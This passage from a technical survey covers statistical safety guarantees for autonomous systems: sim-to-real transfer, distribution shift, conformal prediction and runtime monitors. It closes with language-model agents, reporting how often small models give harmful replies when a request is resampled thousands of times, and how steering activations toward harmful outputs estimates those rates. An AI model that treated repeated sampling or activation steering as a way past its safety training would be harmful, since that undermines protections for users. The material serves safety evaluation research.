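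Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a backup so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it contains no faults. The engineer estimates the probability that it is imperfect, say 1%. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. An accident requires both an imperfect backup and a failure of the main system, so if the main system fails with probability 0.001, the probability of an accident is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The engineer can multiply the two numbers because whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on which situation comes up.

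The 1% is a judgment about a proof and a design, and no series of tests can measure it directly. It must also account for everything the backup relies on. If the backup brakes only when the main system's camera detects a pedestrian, both systems fail when the camera fails, and the engineer cannot justify calling the backup possibly perfect.

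## Does a guarantee from simulation hold for the real system?

Most of the failure probabilities in the previous sections describe simulated systems. If a simulated car brakes better than the real one, or simulated pedestrians are more careful than real ones, a bound that holds in the simulator can fail on the road. This difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. It can also make a system look worse than it is. At first, the simulated robot at Bristol dropped its object in about a fifth of handovers, while the real one dropped it in 3 of 100 attempts.

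### From the simulator to a test track

The 2.5-metre rule for the car and the pedestrian comes from an experiment by Fremont and colleagues at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and built a copy of it in a driving simulator. The driving software Apollo controlled both the simulated car and a real Lincoln. In each test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. A Scenic program randomly chose how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

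The researchers simulated 1,294 tests, and 2% of them violated the rule. They then picked seven tests to repeat on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but had similar settings to failed tests, and two whose neighbours had all passed. A motorised pulley pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, of which the study reports 23:

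| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
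| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The distances are measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. In the run with a closest distance of 2.06 metres, the car hit the dummy.

The simulator's predictions were informative. Five of the eight runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track, and 14 of the 15 it predicted to be safe were safe. If the predictions were unrelated to the track results, a split this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But with so few runs, the simulator's accuracy is uncertain. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals would be 24% to 91% for the unsafe predictions and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat only seven tests.

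When nearly all simulated tests pass, even a small error rate among the passes can mean that simulation misses more real failures than it catches. On the track, 14 of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation also passed. If the track rates applied to all the simulated tests, five eighths of the 2% that failed in simulation would fail in reality, as would one fifteenth of the 98% that passed. The real failure rate would be 7.8%, almost four times the simulated rate, and more than four fifths of the failures would come from tests that had passed in simulation. This estimate overstates the problem, because ten of the 15 runs repeated tests chosen for their closeness to failures.

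The track runs were most useful for diagnosing the software. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

### How far apart were the trajectories?

Some of the differences came from the track equipment rather than the simulator. For example, a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, so the timing was never exactly as planned. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual settings from the records of four track runs and used them to simulate each run five times.

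They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which pairs up the points of two trajectories in order and measures the worst mismatch in position or time. A distance of 1 can mean that two otherwise identical trajectories are 1 metre apart at a single point, or that one is 1 second behind the other. The average distance between a real trajectory and its simulated copies ranged from 5.1 to 10.9. With dynamic time warping, which averages the mismatch over the whole trajectory, the distances were 0.9 to 1.4. So the trajectories were usually about a metre apart, with much larger errors at the worst moments. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly.

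The five simulations of the same run also differed from one another, by 1.1 to 3.7 on the Skorokhod scale. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from the timing of its connection to the simulator. A single simulation of a test therefore doesn't show what the car will do even when the same test is simulated again.

An engineer can transfer temporal-logic guarantees from a simulator to the real system if she has a limit on how far real traces can be from simulated ones in the Skorokhod metric. Researchers call this closeness conformance. For example, if the real and simulated distances between the car and the pedestrian never differ by more than 0.5 metres, and the simulated distance always stays above 3 metres, the real distance always stays above 2.5. If they could differ by 5 metres, the simulated distance would have to stay above 7.5 metres to give the same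 guarantee, but in all seven selected tests the simulated car came within 6 metres of the pedestrian.

Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car from simulation alone. A more accurate simulator would reduce the difference between simulated and real behavior, but applying a guarantee to the real car also requires a limit on that difference that holds for every test. An engineer can't get that limit from measurements of four runs.

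### Three sources of error

He and colleagues split the error in a simulated failure rate into three parts:

real failure probability ≤ observed failure rate + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error

Sampling error is the difference between the observed failure rate in the simulated runs and the simulator's true failure probability. System-model error comes from differences between the simulated car and the real car, such as in their brakes or camera images. Environment-model error comes from differences between the simulated streets, weather and road users and the real ones. The formula gives an upper limit because the errors can partly cancel.

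Suppose the simulated car fails only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A pedestrian does this in 1% of simulated scenes, and the car fails in 1% of those, so its failure probability in simulation is 1 in 10,000. The real car fails in 3% of such scenes because its camera is worse than the simulated one, which adds 2 in 10,000. On real streets, pedestrians step out in 2% of scenes, which adds another 3 in 10,000. The true failure probability is 6 in 10,000.

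After a million simulated runs, the engineer would estimate 1 in 10,000, with a 95% margin of about 0.2 in 10,000. A billion runs would shrink the margin to less than 0.01 in 10,000, but the estimate would still be a sixth of the true value, because more runs reduce only the sampling error. Importance sampling and splitting give a precise estimate for the simulator with fewer runs, but they also reduce only the sampling error.

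Proofs don't close the gap either. He and colleagues show that proving the system safe in some situations and simulating only the rest, as ScenicProver does, reduces the sampling error but leaves the other two errors unchanged. Those errors come only from situations in which the system can fail, and the proof doesn't remove any of these.

Some tests reduce only one of the two model errors. Feng et al. drove a real car among virtual traffic, so they didn't have to model the car's engine and brakes, but they still relied on a model of other drivers. He et al. suggest ways to estimate both errors, such as comparing how likely each situation is in the simulator and in reality. They say both errors are hard to estimate, and they don't calculate either for an actual system.

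### Assuming a limit on the gap

An engineer can extend a bound from simulation to the real system by assuming a limit on how much the two differ. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives bounds from simulated runs that tolerate a specified difference between the simulated and real distributions. In the simplest case, the engineer adds the assumed difference to her bound. If 1,000 simulated runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, and she assumes that the real probability is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the simulated one, her bound for the real system is 0.8%. She cannot tell from the simulated runs whether 0.5 points is enough, and a more cautious assumption gives a weaker bound.

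A simulation-gap function allows the size of the gap to depend on what the robot is doing. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. The simple model predicts that a robot in state x that receives command u will move to state f(x, u). The simulator's answer f̂(x, u, w) also depends on the noise w. For each component i of the state, such as a coordinate or the heading, the gap function γᵢ limits how far apart the two are on average after one step:

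|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

To find γ, the researchers spread sample points over all possible states. At each point they try every command from a fixed list, run the simulator 1,000 times and compare its average output with the simple model's. They fit a function that lies above all the measured differences, then add margins for states between the sample points and for error in the averages. A program then designs a controller that works in the simple model even if every step is off by up to γ.

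They tried this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier method, which ignored the noise, caused collisions in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller caused none. By the zero-failure rule, its collision probability in the simulator from that starting position is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

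The guarantee covers less than this result suggests, because it applies only to the robot's average trajectory. Individual runs can still collide with obstacles. If a robot driving between two pillars hits the left one in half its runs and the right one in the other half, its average trajectory still passes safely between them.

The method also needs two assumptions about the simulator. First, the average outcome of a step must change with the state at no more than a known rate (Lipschitz continuity). Otherwise the method could miss a large gap between two sample points, for example where a wheel hits a kerb. Second, the noise must have a known maximum variance. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate both limits from data and multiply the estimated variance by about ten to be safe.

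The paper reports a 95.95% probability that the guarantee for the TurtleBot holds, but its published settings give about 57%. Its formula divides the maximum variance by the squared margin times the number of runs to get the chance that an average is off by more than the margin. For the first coordinate, this is 0.007/(0.01² × 1,000), or 7%, but the paper reports 0.28%. A margin of 0.05 would give 0.28%, so the published margin may be a misprint. The formula also applies to one state and command at a time, while the controller needs the limit to hold at every state along the robot's path. The proof doesn't add up the chances of error over those states.

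The method compares a simple model with a detailed simulator, both of which are software, so it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap despite its name. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely resembles reality, and they plan to use real data in future work. That would be laborious with the present procedure, because someone would have to place a real robot in each sampled state and repeat every command 1,000 times.

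### Correcting simulations with real trials

If real trials are possible but expensive, the engineer can use a few of them to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms with a method named SureSim. They run a small number of paired trials, in which the real robot and the simulated one attempt the same task from the same starting position, and a larger number of trials in simulation only. The estimate is

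average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of all simulated trials. In the paired trials, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% of the time in reality. The simulated success rate is 8 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%. This correction works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the paired trials estimate its average error.

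Whether the correction saves real trials depends on how often the simulated and real results agree in individual trials. In 100 paired trials with the averages above, the 80 real successes alone give an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the simulator is wrong in only eight trials, each time predicting a success where the real robot fails, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The engineer would need about 217 real trials to match that precision without a simulator. But a simulator with the same average could be wrong in 24 trials, with 16 false successes and eight false failures. The standard error would then be 4.8 points, and she would do better to ignore the simulator.

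Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by scaling the simulated results according to how well they predict the real ones. With n paired trials and k further simulated ones, the best scaling multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.7 can save at most about half the real trials, however many simulations the engineer runs, and a correlation of 0.3 can save at most 9%. In the two examples above, the correlations are about 0.74 and 0.12. Luo and colleagues report that the method consistently reduced the uncertainty of the estimate in tests on self-driving and on a four-legged robot.

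That formula gives the estimate's variance, but a guaranteed interval is harder to derive. Badithela and colleagues point out that Sim2Val has to estimate the variance from the data, so with few trials its intervals may contain the true value less often than stated. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, but the saving is smaller.

In one test, a robot arm trained to pick up a tomato was tried on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The researchers scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. With 60 paired trials and 700 more simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, a more general robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction just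 over 20%. The researchers ran up to 50,000 additional simulations, but the benefit levelled off within 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials.

In a third test, simulation didn't help. π0 did almost perfectly from three easier starting positions, with an average real score of 0.983. The simulator didn't predict which attempts would go wrong, as the correlation between real and simulated scores was only −0.05. The difference between the two scores varied about twice as much as the real scores did, so the correction added more uncertainty than it removed. Safety engineers will often face this situation, because a system that is nearly ready for use rarely fails.

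The paired trials and the additional simulations also have to come from the same distribution, and in these experiments they may not have. The researchers had no 3D models of other objects in their real collection, so they used objects from a library for the additional simulations. For π0 in the second test, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the objects with real trials and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula gives an estimate of about 0.777, although the real robot averaged 0.825. If the library objects were harder, the estimate is almost 0.05 too low for the objects the researchers cared about.

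Some studies report strong correlations between the simulated and real performance of different controllers. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares several trained controllers, each tested from 20 starting positions per task, in reality and in a simulator that a neural network learned from data. Controllers that did better in the simulator also did better in reality, though the simulated scores were slightly too high. Such correlations help an engineer choose a controller, but they don't show that the simulator can predict the result of an individual trial, which the correction needs.

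Real and simulated results can't always be paired exactly. For example, an engineer may have real records from last year's software but simulations only of the new version. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such mixed data to predict the real result of a test, then corrects the network's average error using real trials of the current system. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in driving and robot-arm tests. The training data can come from anywhere, but the real trials used for the correction must come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

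### Bounds that hold for any simulator

Simulations can also guide the statistical analysis without their results being counted in the estimate. In the betting method for confidence sequences, an engineer bets on the result of each run and rejects a candidate failure probability once her winnings from betting against it are large enough. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use a collection of simulators to choose the bets and only real results to settle them. After each real trial, their method gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but they can't invalidate the guarantee.

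Across artificial data and tests of three real robots, the intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with up to 30 real trials and only 10% with up to ten. Much of the reduction may not come from simulating the robot, since in two of the three robot studies Chen and Weng had no simulator and used a collection of generic probability distributions instead. In the third, three physics simulations of a humanoid did about as well overall as a much larger generic collection, though they narrowed the interval faster at the start.

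A method whose bound stays valid however inaccurate the simulator is, such as SureSim, can't greatly reduce the number of real trials needed to rule out rare failures. If the simulator doesn't reproduce a fault, only real runs can show how often it occurs. Claiming a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence therefore still takes the 2,995 failure-free real runs that the zero-failure rule requires. To claim a lower failure rate from fewer real runs, an engineer has to assume something about the simulator's accuracy.

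Real-world evidence about a new system can also come from records of an old one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, consider a robot that already operates safely with one controller while engineers train a replacement in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, uses importance sampling to evaluate the replacement using only real records of the old controller. If the old controller brakes with probability 0.25 in some situation and the new one would brake with probability 0.5, a record in which the robot braked there gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 for that step. Dejavu multiplies the weights for successive steps and uses the weighted records to estimate how much harm the new controller would cause on average. The replacement takes over only if an upper bound on this average is below a fixed limit.

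The bound does not depend on the simulator. An inaccurate simulator tends to produce replacements that fail the test or need more records to pass it. Tangri and Calliess tried the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators and report that the results support the theory.

The method works only for controllers that choose their actions partly at random, with known probabilities. If the old controller never brakes in some situation, its records can't show what happens when the new one does. The weights must also stay below a known maximum, which is difficult in long runs because many of them are multiplied together. Training the new controller to stay close to the old one helps. When a weight exceeds the maximum, the program reduces it to the maximum, which makes the new controller look safer than it is. The engineer can detect this by checking the average weight, which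 should be 1 and falls if the program has reduced the weights too much. The guarantee limits only average harm, so a new controller can pass and still occasionally cause a serious accident.

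## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change after testing?

A bound on the car's failure probability could stop holding after testing, even if the simulator reproduced the test streets perfectly. The bound applies to the average over the distribution of situations from which the engineer drew the tests. Snow, a detector update or a change in how pedestrians behave would each expose the car to a different distribution.

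### What an average can hide

Suppose 98% of the test scenes have dry roads, where the car fails in 2 runs out of 10,000, and 2% have snow, where it fails in 4 runs out of 100. Its overall failure probability is

0.98 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.000996,

which is just within a limit of one in a thousand. In a snowstorm, though, the car fails 40 times as often as this average. Running more tests from the same mix makes the average more precise, but it is already correct.

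A test record with no failures supports a weaker guarantee for a rare condition than for the whole mix of conditions tested. It takes 2,995 failure-free runs to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If only about 60 of those runs are in snow, the bound for snow is 4.9%. To claim 0.1% for each kind of weather, the engineer needs 2,995 failure-free runs in each. That is easy for two conditions, but ten yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness, rain and roadworks, have 1,024 combinations, which would take about three million runs.

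### How much a change can add

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A failure is an event, so

failure probability in new conditions ≤ failure probability in tested conditions + total variation distance.

If tests show a failure probability of at most 0.001 and the new distribution is 0.02 away from the tested one, the bound rises to 0.021. Nearly all of this comes from the change in conditions, so more tests would barely lower it.

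The inequality gives a worst-case bound. If the share of snowy scenes doubles from 2% to 4% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.02 and the bound is 2.1%, but the car's failure probability rises only to 0.18%. The bound is higher because it covers the case where the car fails in every added situation, as it might if the extra 2% were trips through smoke that blinds the camera.

An engineer who knows what will change can get a much tighter bound. If she assumes that snow will make up at most 10% of scenes and that the failure rates in snow and on dry roads will stay the same, the worst case is 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.42%. The general inequality gives 8.1% for the same change. The tighter bound doesn't cover changes she left out, such as smoke.

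### Conformal prediction

Much of the recent work on changing conditions builds on conformal prediction, a method of putting a margin around a prediction. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in autonomous systems. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the engineer wants a margin that is too small at most 5% of the time:

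1. She collects 99 recordings of pedestrians that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each one, she measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. She sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin.

If nothing distinguishes the next pedestrian from the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With K recorded errors and a permitted miss rate of δ, the engineer uses the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin. If the margin is 1.2 metres and the car plans to stay 3.7 metres from the predicted position, the pedestrian will be at least 2.5 metres away with a probability of at least 95%. To cover a whole path instead of one moment, she ranks the largest error along each recorded path.

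The method works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, but it gives no finite margin if the calculated rank is higher than the number of errors. A miss rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 recordings, and a miss rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999.

The guarantee's main assumption is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but ninety-nine frames of the same pedestrian followed by a frame of a different one do not.

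The 95% is also an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how much this matters on 49,787 recorded vehicle movements. Their simple predictor assumed each vehicle would keep its speed and heading for six seconds. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning the vehicle should end up within the margin 90% of the time, and calculated the margin from 1,000 prediction errors. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage averaged 90.1% but reached 90% in only 55% of the repetitions.

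The engineer can fix this by choosing a higher rank. In the pedestrian example, using the 98th smallest error keeps the miss rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of possible sets of recordings. In Long and colleagues' experiment, three such corrections reached 90% coverage in 89% to 100% of repetitions and increased the average margin from 24.0 metres to between 24.8 and 26.8 metres.

### New places, manoeuvres and weather

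The same recordings show that a less obvious change can do more harm than an obvious one. When Long and colleagues compared Boston with Singapore, 90% of predictions had errors of at most 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. But a margin calculated from vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles, because the predictor assumed they would keep going straight.

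A change can also make the margin larger than necessary. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a margin calculated from traffic slower than 5 metres per second covered 99.8% of faster traffic, against a target of 90%. Fast vehicles tend to follow straighter paths, which are easier to predict. The paper concludes that coverage survives a change of speed, but the only change tested was from slow to fast. A margin calculated from fast traffic would presumably be too small for slow traffic.

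Poor images reduce coverage too. Long and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on clear photographs so that its list of possible labels would include the right one 90% of the time. As random noise in the photographs increased, the actual share fell from 87% to 50%.

Recalculating the margin with new recordings from the changed conditions restores the guarantee, but someone has to collect those recordings first. In the paper on slow and fast traffic, researchers also tested a predictor on five pedestrian scenes, each left out of training. They calculated the margin from half of each scene's data, and it covered 90.9% of the other half on average.

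### Guarantees for a range of distributions

Distributionally robust methods give a guarantee for every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one. For the pedestrian, suppose the engineer assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.02. The change can then add at most 2 percentage points to the miss rate, so she calculates a margin for 3% instead of 5%, using the 97th smallest of the 99 errors. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, no finite margin could guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, however many recordings she had, because the change alone could cause that many misses. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand requires a distance below 0.001.

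Even a slight physical change can exceed that. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated a swarm of five drones flying among obstacles. Partway through a flight, their monitor predicts the rest, computes how robustly the prediction satisfies a drone's specification, and subtracts a margin for error. If the result is positive, the drone should meet its specification with a probability of at least 80%.

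When the researchers lowered the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9, they estimated the distance between the old and new distributions of prediction errors at 0.172. To keep the miss rate at 20%, they had to calculate the margin for a miss rate of about 2.8%. This robust margin exceeded the 80% target on average, while the ordinary margin fell short of it. But they estimated the distance from 500 flights at the new speed, and an engineer with that many flights could calculate an ordinary margin from them directly. The robust margin is useful when she can justify a limit on the change before she has new data.

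Other distance measures treat small and large changes separately. In one that Long and colleagues used, every error may grow by up to a fixed amount, and a fixed share of cases may change completely. For the change from straight driving to turning, they set these limits at 5 metres and 5%. This increased the margin from 20.3 metres to between 30.2 and 36.7 metres, depending on the method, and raised coverage above 90%. A 30-metre radius is too large to be much use for planning in city traffic, though a better predictor would need a smaller one. Every such method they compare requires the engineer to supply the size of the change.

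The approach also extends from single predictions to whole trajectories. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses simulated trajectories to compute a region around them that contains the real system's trajectory with a stated probability, as long as the real distribution is within a stated distance of the simulator's.

### Road users who react

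The car can also change the conditions itself. Pedestrians who learn that autonomous cars always stop for them may step out more often. If engineers then make the car more cautious, pedestrians may adapt again, so each new version of the car can create a new distribution of pedestrian behavior.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues studied this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), using a simulated pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. The car's predictor did not account for this reaction. They wanted the pedestrian's whole path to stay within a margin around the predicted path in 90% of runs. With a fixed margin of about 0.54, it did so in almost no runs. Recalculating the margin after each change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because the data always came from the previous plan.

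Their method adds an allowance for the reaction to the next plan. Let q be the margin calculated from the latest data, r the current margin and r′ the next one. The number κ limits how much the others' behaviour can change for each unit of change in the margin. The next margin must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When the data support a smaller margin, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a second test, with six simulated drones, the researchers started with a cautious margin of 8 metres and set κ to 0.6. The first 200 flights gave q = 1.31, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. The margin fell to about 1 metre by the fifth round. In the pedestrian test, the margin settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target.

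Coverage is a stricter test than avoiding collisions. In the drone test, even the simpler methods' margins led to no collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. The guarantee also requires a safe starting margin and a correct κ, which reflects how strongly the engineer assumes others will react. A pedestrian who panics and runs back may react more strongly than assumed.

### Attackers

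An attacker looks for situations where the system fails. Suppose the detector misses anyone wearing a jacket with a certain printed pattern. That pattern may never have come up in a million random tests, but an attacker can make it appear every time. The engineer then needs to know the failure rate under the attacker's most damaging action, which a bound on the average failure rate doesn't provide.

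Exhaustive proofs are stronger here because they hold for every input in a set, regardless of how often each occurs. A proof that a classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 also covers changes of that size designed by an attacker, but not a printed pattern that changes some pixels by far more. Adversarially robust conformal prediction, on which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues base their method, also tolerates disturbances only up to a fixed size, and the engineer has to decide how large a disturbance an attacker could cause.

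### Retraining and updates

An update changes the system rather than its surroundings, and it can make the system worse even when it is meant to improve it. For example, extra training on images of the runway intersection made one of the TaxiNet networks worse. Vin and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning a network can invalidate all earlier analysis of the system.

Vin and colleagues argue that dividing the system into components reduces the work, because engineers need to retest only the parts that have changed. An unchanged component's proof can be reused safely if its assumptions still hold, but its test results may not carry over, because they depend on the conditions in which it was tested. For example, a new braking rule may let the car get closer to the one ahead, so the unchanged distance sensors now operate at distances that were rare in their tests. Their old failure rate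 is an average over a distribution of distances that no longer matches how the car drives.

Seshia and colleagues conclude that if a system keeps learning while in use, engineers must either account for future changes in the original verification or repeat the verification as the system learns.

### Harms missing from the specification

All these methods count only violations of the specification. The 2.5-metre rule in the track tests, for example, measured distance from the centre of the car, so a car could come within half a metre of a pedestrian straight ahead and still pass.

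The rule also covers only the pedestrian's safety. A car that never moves satisfies the formula, and so does one that brakes sharply for no reason and causes a crash behind it.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specification mining, in which a program infers likely requirements from recorded behaviour. This can reveal unwritten rules that engineers follow, but the program may miss a harm that never occurred in the recordings.

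Engineers can estimate how much a specification misses by having people review a random sample of the runs that passed. If the reviewers find no harm in 299 such runs, then at 95% confidence, at most 1% of passing runs contain a harm they would recognise. They would still miss harms that appear only later or that affect people outside the recording.

### Monitoring assumptions during operation

When a guarantee depends on conditions, the car can check them as it drives. Seshia and colleagues want these conditions to be strong enough to ensure that the car meets its specification, quick to check and, if there is a human operator, easy to explain. They also want them to be as weak as possible, so that the car can operate in more places, but these aims conflict. A proof may need to assume only that no pedestrian will step out within 15 metres, but the car can't check that in advance. It can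 more easily check that there is no pedestrian within 15 metres of the lane, but that condition rules out most city streets.

The car can also adjust its margin to the conditions it observes. In *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the system measures a quantity such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model produces synthetic data for the measured value, and the system calculates a margin from these data, with an allowance for the model's inaccuracy. In a simulator of moving agents, a planner with a margin from fixed training data violated safety more often than one using this method. The method depends on measuring the right quantity, since a system that measures only traffic density won't detect ice.

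Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the margin after each prediction, once it is known whether the outcome fell within the margin. With a target miss rate of 5% and a typical form of the rule, one miss widens the margin as much as 19 successes narrow it, so the miss rate approaches 5% over a long period. But the average could still be 5% if the margin were too small throughout a snowstorm and too large for months afterwards.

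A monitor can also switch the system off outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. Since nobody can write an exact rule for what snow looks like to a camera, the monitor may itself be a trained network, and it will make mistakes. Suppose the car's failure probability inside its domain is at most 0.1%, it is outside the domain in 2% of situations, and the monitor recognises 90% of those. If handing over control is always safe, the overall failure probability is at most

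0.1% + 2% × 10% = 0.3%,

even if the car fails in every situation that the monitor overlooks. Without the monitor, the bound would be 2.1%. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal situations, about a third of all its alarms are false, and each one interrupts the trip.

The 90% is another average over a distribution of tests. A monitor that learned from examples of snow and fog may not recognise smoke. If it doesn't, and all the unfamiliar situations involve smoke, the bound returns to 2.1%. A monitor can also fail together with the system it protects if both rely on the same camera. If low sun blinds that camera, the car may drive on without an alarm. A light sensor that measures glare directly would be less likely to fail at the same moment.

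## Do these guarantees carry over to agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model uses the model's text to choose actions, such as sending an email, running code or directing a household robot. The sampling formulas don't depend on what is inside a system, so they apply to such an agent as they do to a car. An engineer can bound how often the agent fails over a stated distribution of prompts or tasks, learn a Markov model from its logs, and prove properties of the ordinary code around it. Deciding which distribution to test on is much harder.

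### Failure bounds over prompts

*Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is statistical model checking with randomly drawn prompts instead of road scenes. If all 299 sampled responses are acceptable, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of responses are unacceptable. Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so the 1% limit applies to the average rate over both the prompts and the model's random choices.

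*BEAVER* (2025) separates the two kinds of chance. For each prompt, it computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation. It then uses a sample of 300 prompts per task to estimate what share of all prompts is risky. In a test for leaked email addresses, for example, a prompt was risky if the model had a more than 10% chance of revealing one. On a task about secure code, the certificate showed with 95% confidence that at least 27% of prompts were risky for every model tested, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

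A bound on the safety of each turn gives a weaker guarantee for a longer conversation. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the guaranteed chance that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) roughly doubles this kind of lower bound by grouping the states of a conversation into modes. Engineers who can sample whole conversations avoid the problem, because 299 conversations without a failure support the 1% bound however many turns each one has.

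### Outputs too rare to sample

A single reply reveals little about how a model handles a prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get round their safety training. They first took the reply each model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random replies to each request. Another model judged which replies were harmful:

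| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never received a harmful reply would still have a 63% chance of counting in the last column.

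Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer replies. They shift the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies, then sample from the resulting unsafe version. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and they can calculate both probabilities exactly. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely there as in the original model. The estimate for the original is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

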